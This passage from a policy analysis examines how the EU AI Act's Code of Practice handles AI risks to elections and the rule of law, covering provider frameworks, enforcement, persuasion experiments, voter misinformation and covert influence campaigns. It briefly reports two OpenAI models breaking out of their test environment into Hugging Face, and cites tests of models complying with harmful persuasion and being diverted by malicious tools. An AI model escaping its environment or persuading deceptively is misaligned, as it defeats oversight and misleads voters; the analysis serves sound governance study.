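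Measure 3.5 requires the company to keep monitoring the model after release, including in its own chatbot if it runs one. The company must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the exemption for similarly safe models applies. This stage may matter more for elections than all the laboratory work, because fifty thousand similar conversations with voters in one region would show up only in the company's logs.

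The Model Report must contain the justification for release, all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office normally receives it by the day of release. Signatories need to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### The risks a provider may cross off

The procedure is much looser for dangers to democracy other than manipulation. For example, a model might give millions of people wrong information about how to vote without persuading anyone of anything. Or several governments might come to rely on one company's model to draft laws and answer citizens' questions, giving that company a good deal of influence over the state.

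The Code's first appendix mentions both kinds of danger. Its examples include "democratic processes", "concentration of power" and false content. Signatories "will draw upon" the examples when they compile their first list of possible risks, so they must at least consider these dangers.

A company can, however, drop risks from its list after analysing the nature and sources of each and deciding which are systemic. The Code's appendix gives three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, taken from the AI Act's definition. One is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. A company that reads those words narrowly will conclude that a model giving wrong polling dates does not qualify. It then has no duty under the Code to write scenarios for that risk, test for it, estimate the harm or set a threshold.

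Other entries in the appendix support keeping such risks on the list. One contributing characteristic of systemic risk is that the risk grows with a model's reach, and the possible sources include the number of end-users and a tendency to produce misinformation. The entry on "lawlessness", a model's tendency to disregard legal duties, is relevant to the rule of law. However, a contributing characteristic only informs the analysis and doesn't make up for a missing essential one.

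Even if a risk stays on the list, the company may define "other appropriate systemic risk acceptance criteria" for it when tiers are unsuitable, an option it does not have for manipulation. This flexibility is sensible for concentration of power, because the power a company gains from its model depends on its customers and competitors as much as on what the model can do. But a company could propose, say, an internal committee's approval as its criterion, and the AI Office would then have to argue about whether that is appropriate.

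The AI Office can limit this discretion in two ways. First, it can question a company's Model Report, which must describe how the company identified risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Officials can ask why the company left risks to democratic processes off its list, although the Code does not expressly require a reason for each rejected risk. Second, the Office can publish evidence that wrong voting information can be a systemic risk. Measure 2.1 requires signatories to take account of relevant information from the Office, so they would have to consider this evidence before ruling out the risk. The second option seems stronger because it works before release and reaches every signatory at once.

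### Reporting an incident during an election

Under Commitment 9, signatories must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm to which the model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, and it runs from the day the company learns of that involvement:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
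- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

No category covers harm to an election. If someone used the model in the example to talk 20,000 people out of voting, the company would have to ask whether this infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the right to vote in European Parliament and municipal elections, but not in national parliamentary elections. Even where the right applies, persuading someone not to vote does not obviously infringe it. The company could therefore decide in good faith that it had nothing to report.

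Where the last category does apply, the fifteen-day deadline is long for an election campaign. A company that discovers the operation ten days before the vote could report it five days after the polls close and still meet the deadline. The general duty to report "without undue delay" supports reporting sooner, but a company under pressure would probably look first to the fifteen-day limit.

The reports would be useful because, for an influence operation, the company alone holds much of the information they must contain. The first report must cover the chain of events, the people affected, the model's role and the company's response, and a root cause analysis follows later.

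### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms without a model in the systemic-risk group, so the safety chapter does not currently apply to them. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the safety chapter. It has therefore made the same commitments on manipulation as OpenAI and Google. It must show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright.

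Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and it is not on the list of signatories. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on it either. Google signed, but it wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Act and the Code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI".

Meta's refusal to sign the Code affects its legal position on manipulation. Article 55 of the AI Act still applies to any Meta model classed as posing systemic risk, but Meta has not accepted the Code's list of specified risks. It could therefore argue that manipulation is not a systemic risk of its model, an argument that signatories have given up.

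### OpenAI's retreat from persuasion, and its partial return

OpenAI once had a threshold for persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities. The first version reserved the highest level, "Critical", for a model that could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief contrary to their own interest (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*).

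In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracks. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), the risk from a tracked capability should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI still tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. For persuasion, it now relies on its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), on restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and on investigations of misuse, including influence operations. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the change in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, whose headline stated that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

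OpenAI did not specify in its announcement which of the five criteria persuasion fails. It may be "instantaneous or irremediable", since opinions usually change slowly and can change back. But that criterion is hard to apply to elections, because the result stands for years even if voters change their minds the next week. thezvi accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a society-wide response, but thought OpenAI was still responsible for its own part.

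OpenAI then signed the Code, which meant it had to assess manipulation as a risk again. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Code and a Californian law. The framework describes the danger more plainly than the Code does. Its definition of harmful manipulation includes "influence operations, election interference, or other coordinated campaigns" to manipulate opinion or undermine democratic processes.

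The framework defines manipulation but doesn't describe a risk tier for it, although it refers to "this risk tier". It describes three tiers for each of the other specified risks, which are cyber offence, chemical and biological threats, and loss of control. OpenAI writes that it currently estimates probability and severity for those three risks but is "still in the early stages" of an approach to manipulation, which it calls "exploratory".

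The company's reason is that it believes manipulation may be best handled at system level, for example by monitoring after release, rather than by evaluating the model beforehand. This argument has some merit. The ability to tailor a conversation is useful to both language teachers and propagandists. A laboratory test can't show who will use the model, whereas monitoring can detect a cluster of accounts sending similar messages to voters. But such monitoring works only while the company runs the model on its own computers, and the Code requires evaluations, estimates and tiers as well as monitoring. The Code lets signatories omit tiers for some risks, but not for manipulation.

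The published framework appears to fall short of Measures 3.4 and 4.1, but it is only a public summary. The Code requires OpenAI to give the AI Office the full, unredacted version, which may contain tiers that the summary lacks.

The general definition of systemic risk in OpenAI's framework gives the example of a model that contributes to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Harm to an election will rarely take either form. The definition isn't limited to such cases, but it gives no comparable measure for effects on votes or trust.

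OpenAI's reports on individual models have kept to the narrower list. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, opens with the results under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI treats all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and none as High in self-improvement. The framework no longer has a category for persuasion, so the models cannot be rated on it. When OpenAI announced the Frontier Governance Framework, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

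### Google DeepMind and the others

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Google DeepMind (2025) described the addition as building on research into how generative AI manipulates people. The framework uses Critical Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the current version, defines these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes further precautions.

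Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that a model reaches Google's level for manipulation if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations with human participants.

This comes closer to what the Code requires than anything in OpenAI's public framework, because it includes a threshold and tests for it. It is less clear whether the threshold is "measurable", because the definition contains no number. The meaning of "substantially" therefore depends on the tests, and the company decides which contexts count as high-stakes. Google DeepMind (2026) described the level as exploratory in March, and wrote that the same evaluations are the foundation for testing its models,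 including Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats manipulation as one of four main risk domains, alongside weapons, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* classifies manipulation as misuse. That category fits the party, the foreign agency and the lobbyist in the earlier example, but it poorly describes other risks to democracy, such as a model accidentally giving the wrong polling date, where nobody has misused the model.

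A threshold for ability also doesn't cover how readily a model will do what a manipulator asks. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, tested how often models tried to persuade users of clearly harmful positions when instructed to. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried in fewer than 10% of cases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused, although its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had tried only 35% of the time. In FAR.AI's earlier tests, only two older and smaller models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, had been more compliant on these topics. Google therefore had the most compliant of the three new models, even though its threshold for manipulation is more explicit than OpenAI's. A compliant model may still be a poor persuader, so a provider should test willingness and effect separately, and the Code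 asks for evaluations of both a model's capabilities and its propensities.

For Anthropic, the FAR.AI result is evidence about Claude's tendency to refuse, which is a safeguard, but not about how persuasive Claude would be if it complied. Anthropic publishes its rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of twelve such policies by AI developers listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Because Anthropic signed the Code, it must also give the AI Office measurable tiers for manipulation, whether or not it publishes them. The same applies to Mistral for any model it has in the systemic-risk group.

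xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports how often the model answers harmful requests, with and without attempts to trick it, and how often a malicious tool or user can divert it from its task. Both are relevant to the persuasive model, whose safeguards are worth little if a campaign can talk its way past them. But neither figure measures how far a conversation with Grok changes anyone's mind, which is what a tier for manipulation would need.

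### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for providers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to act through the AI Office to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

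The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where these are not enough. The Office had been holding such dialogues for a year when those powers took effect, so a provider may have had to answer questions about its manipulation tiers long before any formal request.

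Signatories also meet in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* summarises the meeting on 17 July 2026, where the Office discussed how information on real-world use could complement tests before release. This gives some support to OpenAI's emphasis on monitoring, but as an addition to testing. The meeting also covered clauses that let a developer change its safety approach when competitors release potentially unsafe models. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has such a clause. The AI Office insisted that companies use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

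On 24 August, after several hacking incidents that involved AI models, the EU sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Commissioner Virkkunen said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the EU had asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

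These topics do not include elections or public debate. The question about monitoring comes closest, because a company that monitors for hacking has some of the tools it would need to detect an influence operation. No reported request or measure under the Act's rules for models, including the follow-up questions of November, has so far concerned democracy.

One of the hacking incidents also tested incident reporting. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, operating outside their test environment, had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, the parliamentarian who had led work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act. Both accounts can be true if the notice came after the post. The Code sets a deadline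 for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but people still disagreed about whether the regulator heard in time. Reporting an operation against an election would be harder, because it would first have to be clear that there was something to report.

How far the AI Office can go beyond the most urgent risks depends partly on its staff. When the Code came out, the chairs and vice-chairs of its safety chapter called for 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. A later study by the policy group Pour Demain found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission was adding staff as enforcement began. The Office's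 new lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate, is known for work on the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. That work is excellent preparation for assessing the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control, but it is less clearly relevant to judging a company's claims about voters.

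People outside the Office could bring it questions about democracy. Mätzler reports that the Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models. Anyone can use the complaint tool to report suspected breaches within the Office's exclusive responsibility, so an election observer who finds that a popular model misleads voters can send the evidence there. The Act's definition of systemic risk leaves open whether the Office would have to treat misleading voters as such a risk.

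The Office has also been trying to buy the expertise it lacks. The EU AI Act Newsletter describes its €9.08 million tender, which has a separate lot for each of the four specified risks and a fifth for "sociotechnical risks". The European Commission's *Technical Assistance for AI Safety* requires contractors in each lot to hold workshops that produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds, and to develop evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission. For manipulation, this would give officials their own threshold to compare with Google DeepMind's and to raise with OpenAI. The sociotechnical lot doesn't correspond to any risk that signatories must assess, so it is the most likely place for work on the risks to democracy that providers may now remove from their lists.

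## What is the evidence that AI models affect elections and public debate?

Researchers have repeatedly shown that a conversation with an AI model can change someone's view on a political question, but nobody has shown that such conversations changed the result of a national election or made a country's public debate better or worse.

The evidence is strongest for persuasion, which researchers have tested in large randomised experiments. Researchers have also counted models' errors about voting, but they have not tracked the voters who received the wrong information. Most of what outsiders know about covert influence campaigns comes from the companies whose models the campaigns used.

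### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Participants then chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, participants in the average condition moved 9.4 points towards the model's side.

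The researchers mainly wanted to know what makes a model persuasive. Larger models were more persuasive, but ten times as much training compute added only about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished model behaves, mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of the same size but with different post-training differed by 3.5 points. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, even though personalised targeting features prominently in the Code's entry on manipulation.

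These results also fit poorly with the Act's compute threshold, because a rule that covers only the largest models would miss some very persuasive ones. The team took a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least twelve candidate replies. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Meta trained the Llama model with less than a tenth of the compute at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities.

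Greater persuasiveness also came with lower accuracy. Across all conditions, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. The falsehoods probably didn't do the persuading, because a model explicitly told to make things up was no more persuasive than one without that instruction. Models seem to persuade by making many claims, and to get more of them wrong when they make so many. A provider that tests for persuasion would miss this unless it also checked accuracy in the same conversations.

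Votes may be harder to change than opinions on transport policy, so *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether conversations with AI could change support for candidates during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published with the study in Nature, the model was instructed to be respectful and factual, and to adapt its arguments to each participant's political preferences.

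The model arguing for Harris moved Trump supporters just under 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shift among opponents was about 10 points. The American effect was probably smaller because most people already had firm opinions of both candidates. Even so, Lin and colleagues found larger effects than researchers usually measure for video adverts. About a third of the shift remained when the team contacted participants again weeks later, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. The British study found a similar result for GPT-4o, with between 36% and 42% of the effect remaining after a month.

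The models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although every model had instructions to be truthful.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team with several of the same members, compared the persuasiveness of AI models with that of ordinary members of the public, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters and 8.2 points further than the ordinary participants. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

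The advantage came largely from speed and volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A provider could impose similar limits, but short, slow replies would frustrate people who use the product for other purposes.

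The Code requires risk tiers, and given these findings, a provider that set its top tier at "clearly better than a professional canvasser" would probably have to place today's leading models in it. The last of the 2026 experiments measured behaviour instead of opinion. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and an AI each asked people to give real money to Save the Children, and the AI raised more than three times as much.

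However, the participants in this research were paid, which gave them a reason to stay in the conversation, whereas voters in an ordinary campaign can simply leave. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested in the 2025 study that this may be the most important limit on AI persuasion, since the long, fact-filled conversations that work best are also the ones people are least likely to seek out. In the election experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). That may have put them on their guard, so the effect could be larger when a campaign hides its purpose. Each participant also heard from only one side, whereas in a real election the opposing party can use the same model.

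Political campaigns and covert operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, according to reports cited in the 2026 study. Researchers have not yet published a randomised test of how such a campaign affects votes.

### Wrong dates and slanted advice

A model can affect an election by giving voters wrong information, such as an incorrect deadline, even if it doesn't argue for anyone. The most detailed recent test comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six models 20 questions about each of ten American states, in both English and Spanish, for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). Fifteen of the questions were ones an ordinary voter might ask about postal voting, registration or identity documents. Analysts compared the answers with official sources.

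In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete. Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%, and twice gave Election Day as 4 November, a day late. All six models did worse in Spanish, where the share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%.

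de la Fuente and colleagues conclude that 12% of the English answers could have seriously misled a voter, which counts the outdated and the wrong ones. That may be too low by their own definitions. They classed an answer as incomplete if its core was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. For that voter, the omission is as bad as an error.

Other features of the test raise the figures. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, where models are most likely to be out of date. They asked each question only once per language, although a model's answers can vary. They reached five of the six models through interfaces for software developers, which may lack the safeguards in the products voters use.

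The test also differed from ordinary use, which could make its figures too high or too low. The models had no account, memory or earlier conversation to draw on, whereas real users add details about themselves and ask follow-up questions. A follow-up might bring out a deadline that the first answer omitted, or it might produce a new mistake.

Other tests in the same year produced very different results:

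- Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).
- A review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides found error rates of up to 48%, as reported by Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*.
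- States United's *AI and Elections* describes answers from ChatGPT and Google AI as incomplete and inconsistent, but also finds that AI platforms are becoming more accurate.

The figures don't measure the same thing, because a question about a polling date has one right answer, while a voter guide may contain dozens of claims about candidates, any of which can be wrong. A provider could therefore choose whichever test suited it. In 2024, expert testers rated about half of the answers from several models inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. Models have very probably improved since then, but nobody can calculate by how much, because the later tests used different questions and markers.

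More encouragingly, models now usually reject false claims about elections. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked models leading questions about matters such as voting machines and ballots cast by noncitizens, and none endorsed the false claims more than 4% of the time. Chatbots may also help people vote. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes research on an AI voter guide, VoteMate, and on whether such tools help people fill gaps in their information and take part.

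All these tests measure the models' answers. To measure the harm, a researcher would have to know how many people asked, how many believed a wrong answer without checking it, and how many of those then failed to vote. The researcher would also need a comparison with other sources, because friends, leaflets and search engines get dates wrong too.

Voting advice is a different problem, because its errors can all favour the same parties. A chatbot that keeps recommending the same two parties puts the others at a disadvantage, whereas one that gives random voters the wrong polling day spreads the lost votes across the parties.

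Before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), compared four well-known chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online tools that match voters with parties (*AP warns*, 2025). Whatever the user asked, the chatbots tended to recommend either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. One of these two came first in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) reported for Euronews that the authority told voters not to use chatbots to choose a party.

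The slant is well documented, but its effect on voters is unknown. The two parties together won 46 of the 150 seats, far below their share of the chatbots' recommendations, and both won fewer seats than at the previous election. They might have lost more without the chatbots. The number who asked for such advice was probably not trivial. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, reported that one in ten citizens was likely to ask AI for election advice. It also warned that many people look for voting advice only in the last days of a campaign, when they have little time to reflect.

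### Covert campaigns

In a covert influence campaign, people hide who they are or whom they work for to sway opinion. OpenAI regularly publishes reports on campaigns it has caught using its models. Its June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, covers ten cases of misuse, including covert influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports also described a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on local computers. Refusals may still hinder people with fewer resources, but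 a provider's evidence that its model refused a request doesn't prove that the refusal made anyone safer.

The same publication describes a network linked to Rybar, a Russian media operation, that used ChatGPT to write batches of social media posts. Some posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI concluded that AI-generated content was not the decisive factor in how many views a post received, and that the popularity of the posting accounts probably mattered more.

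More cases followed in 2026. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), users invented American personas and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that in August the company banned accounts from Russia that were promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

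These reports show that states and their helpers use AI for propaganda. They are much weaker evidence of how common this is or whether it works. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, can't see how people use models that run on their own computers, and can count views but can't tell whether the propaganda changed anyone's mind. It also has a stake in the American debates about AI.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, Science, 2026), 22 researchers expect future campaigns to be far more effective. They describe groups of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, coordinate with each other, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. Thousands of these agents could join online communities, agree with one another in different words and give everyone else the impression that most people hold a certain view. Older fake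 accounts are easier to detect because many of them post the same text at the same time.

Schroeder and colleagues offer mostly a forecast. They call the possible harms "conditional claims" and name trends that could weaken them, including public scepticism and people's return to trusted news outlets. They also report a precedent that counts against their forecast. During Russia's campaign on Twitter before the 2016 American election, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues respond that relying on human staff limited the scale and speed of that campaign, and that AI agents would remove those limits.

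Whether they are right depends on what limited earlier campaigns. If it was the cost of writing posts, models have largely removed that limit. The Rybar posts suggest it was the difficulty of finding an audience, in which case more posts will achieve little. Agents that spend months gaining followers in real communities might overcome that problem too, but Schroeder and colleagues give no example of this.

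Propagandists can also try to influence the chatbots themselves. A pro-Kremlin group of websites called the Pravda network publishes the same articles on hundreds of domains. The sites are badly designed and have few human readers, so Schroeder and colleagues infer that they are meant for the software that collects text for AI models. Two studies from 2025 reached different results on how well this works. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues found in *Grooming or data voids?* that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning.

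The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard built its questions around false stories that the network had spread, and some of those stories may have few other sources. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots use such sites mainly when reliable ones have not covered a subject, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue reached a similar conclusion about subjects with few authoritative sources. If so, propaganda enters chatbots' answers mostly through live web search, not through training. The company that runs the search could then block the sites within hours, while removing a false claim learned in training would take much longer.

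### From one conversation to a national vote

A rough estimate of AI persuasion's effect on an election, based on the persuasion experiments, requires three numbers: the effect of one conversation, the share of voters who have one, and the share of the effect that lasts until polling day.

Imagine a country with 40 million voters. A campaign uses a model to talk with 1% of them, or 400,000 people. Suppose that the conversation wins over 4 in every 100, which is roughly the American result, and that a third of those people still feel the same way when they vote:

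400,000 × 0.04 × 1/3 ≈ 5,300 votes

That is about 0.013% of all votes. The table shows how the result changes with the number of people reached and the size of the effect. The 10-point column uses the result from Canada and Poland. All the figures assume that a third of the effect lasts.

| Share of voters reached | Votes gained, 4-point effect | Votes gained, 10-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (40,000 people) | about 530 | about 1,300 |
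| 1% (400,000 people) | about 5,300 | about 13,000 |
| 10% (4 million people) | about 53,000 | about 133,000 |

The calculation makes two assumptions that favor the campaign. It treats a 4-point shift on a scale as 4 new votes per 100 people, but the average can also move by 4 points if everyone warms slightly to a candidate and nobody changes their vote. It also assumes that the other side does nothing.

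Of the three inputs, the share of voters reached is by far the least known. A persuasive model could reach 0.1% of voters or 10%, and there is no good public evidence to show which is closer. By comparison, the effects on candidate preference differ by a factor of two and a half, and the two estimates of how much of the effect lasts are both between a third and 42%, at least for the first few weeks.

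The available figures describe people who choose to consult a chatbot. About 10% of Americans get news from chatbots, according to surveys that de la Fuente and colleagues cite. Far fewer seem to ask how to vote. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) and found that 0.51% of American conversations were about elections or voting. Only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for, which is around 25 conversations even if the whole sample was American. On Election Day, more than 5% of American conversations were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). But these figures count conversations, not voters, and cover only Anthropic's own product. Its chatbot is also supposed to help users reach their own conclusions, unlike a model working for a party.

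In Poland's 2025 presidential run-off, Karol Nawrocki beat Rafał Trzaskowski by 50.9% to 49.1%, so about 0.9% of voters switching sides would have changed the result. If persuasive conversations shifted support by 10 points and a third of that effect lasted, Trzaskowski's campaign would have needed to reach more than a quarter of all voters this way, even if Nawrocki's campaign did not respond. No campaign is known to have come near that scale.

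The danger is more plausible in two other situations. The first is a vote that few people follow closely. Anthropic found that users were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding how to vote in judicial elections and on ballot measures than in prominent races. Voters in such contests have weaker opinions and fewer other sources of information, and a few hundred votes can settle the result. The second is a slant in a popular chatbot itself, which was the example that worried the Act's negotiators. The provider already has an audience, so it doesn't need a campaign to reach voters. If 10% of the 40 million voters used a chatbot that moved them by 1 point, and a third of that effect lasted, the favoured party would gain about 13,000 votes.

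### What observers of real elections have found

About half the world's population lived in countries with national elections in 2024, and many people predicted beforehand that AI fakes would be widespread. The reviews that followed were mostly reassuring. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan found that half of the 78 cases of AI use in elections they examined had no deceptive purpose. They also judged that people could have produced most of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the US result, partly because there was too little data.

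These reviews are out of date because they dealt mainly with fake images, audio and video, and predate the models that out-argued champion debaters. They also couldn't have detected a small effect. Even in the table's case of 10% reach and a 4-point effect, the shift is only 0.13 percentage points. A typical opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, and a perfectly random poll would need more than half a million people to measure a shift that small. Observers would therefore report "no measurable effect" whether AI had no influence or had moved 50,000 votes.

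Monitoring of the 2025 and 2026 elections has produced more evidence about the use of AI models than about their effect on results. The Dutch authority found slanted advice, and the American tests found errors. Anthropic wrote in its review of the midterms that misuse remained rare. Before the vote, about 0.002% of the American conversations in its sample had broken its election rules, at most a handful of cases. The figure is useful, and only Anthropic could have produced it, but it covers one provider, which is not among the larger ones by number of users. It also counts only the misuse that Anthropic recognised.

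Effects on trust and public debate are even harder to measure. Schroeder and colleagues describe several that seem plausible. People may stop trusting anything they read once they know machines write much of it. Genuine users may be accused of being bots, and citizens may withdraw into private groups. But private groups can also be safer and better informed, and distrust of anonymous posts may send some readers back to professional journalists.

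Persuasion studies randomly assign individuals to talk to a model or not. This method is of limited help in measuring effects on public debate, because everyone in a country shares the same debate, including people who never use AI. A better test would randomly assign whole towns, for instance by offering an AI voter guide in some and not others, and then compare turnout, local news and what residents believe about one another. It would need many towns and would still miss effects that spread nationally.

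## What would harm to the rule of law mean for an AI model?

Both the Act and the Code name the rule of law among their aims, but the Code's list of risks does not include it. A provider that wanted to assess harm to the rule of law would first have to define that harm.

At least three effects of AI models could count as harm to the rule of law. Models can degrade legal work, for example when a judge relies on a precedent that a chatbot invented. This harm is the best documented but probably the least serious. Models can also break the law themselves while carrying out tasks with little supervision. Finally, they can replace officials who now restrain people in power by refusing to carry out unlawful orders.

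### Invented law in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case against an airline, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned the citations, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects such cases from around the world in his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 1,455 cases in May 2026 and 2,334 by late November. Most involve people who represent themselves. In October, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found that 885 of the 1,492 American entries involved such people and 587 involved lawyers.

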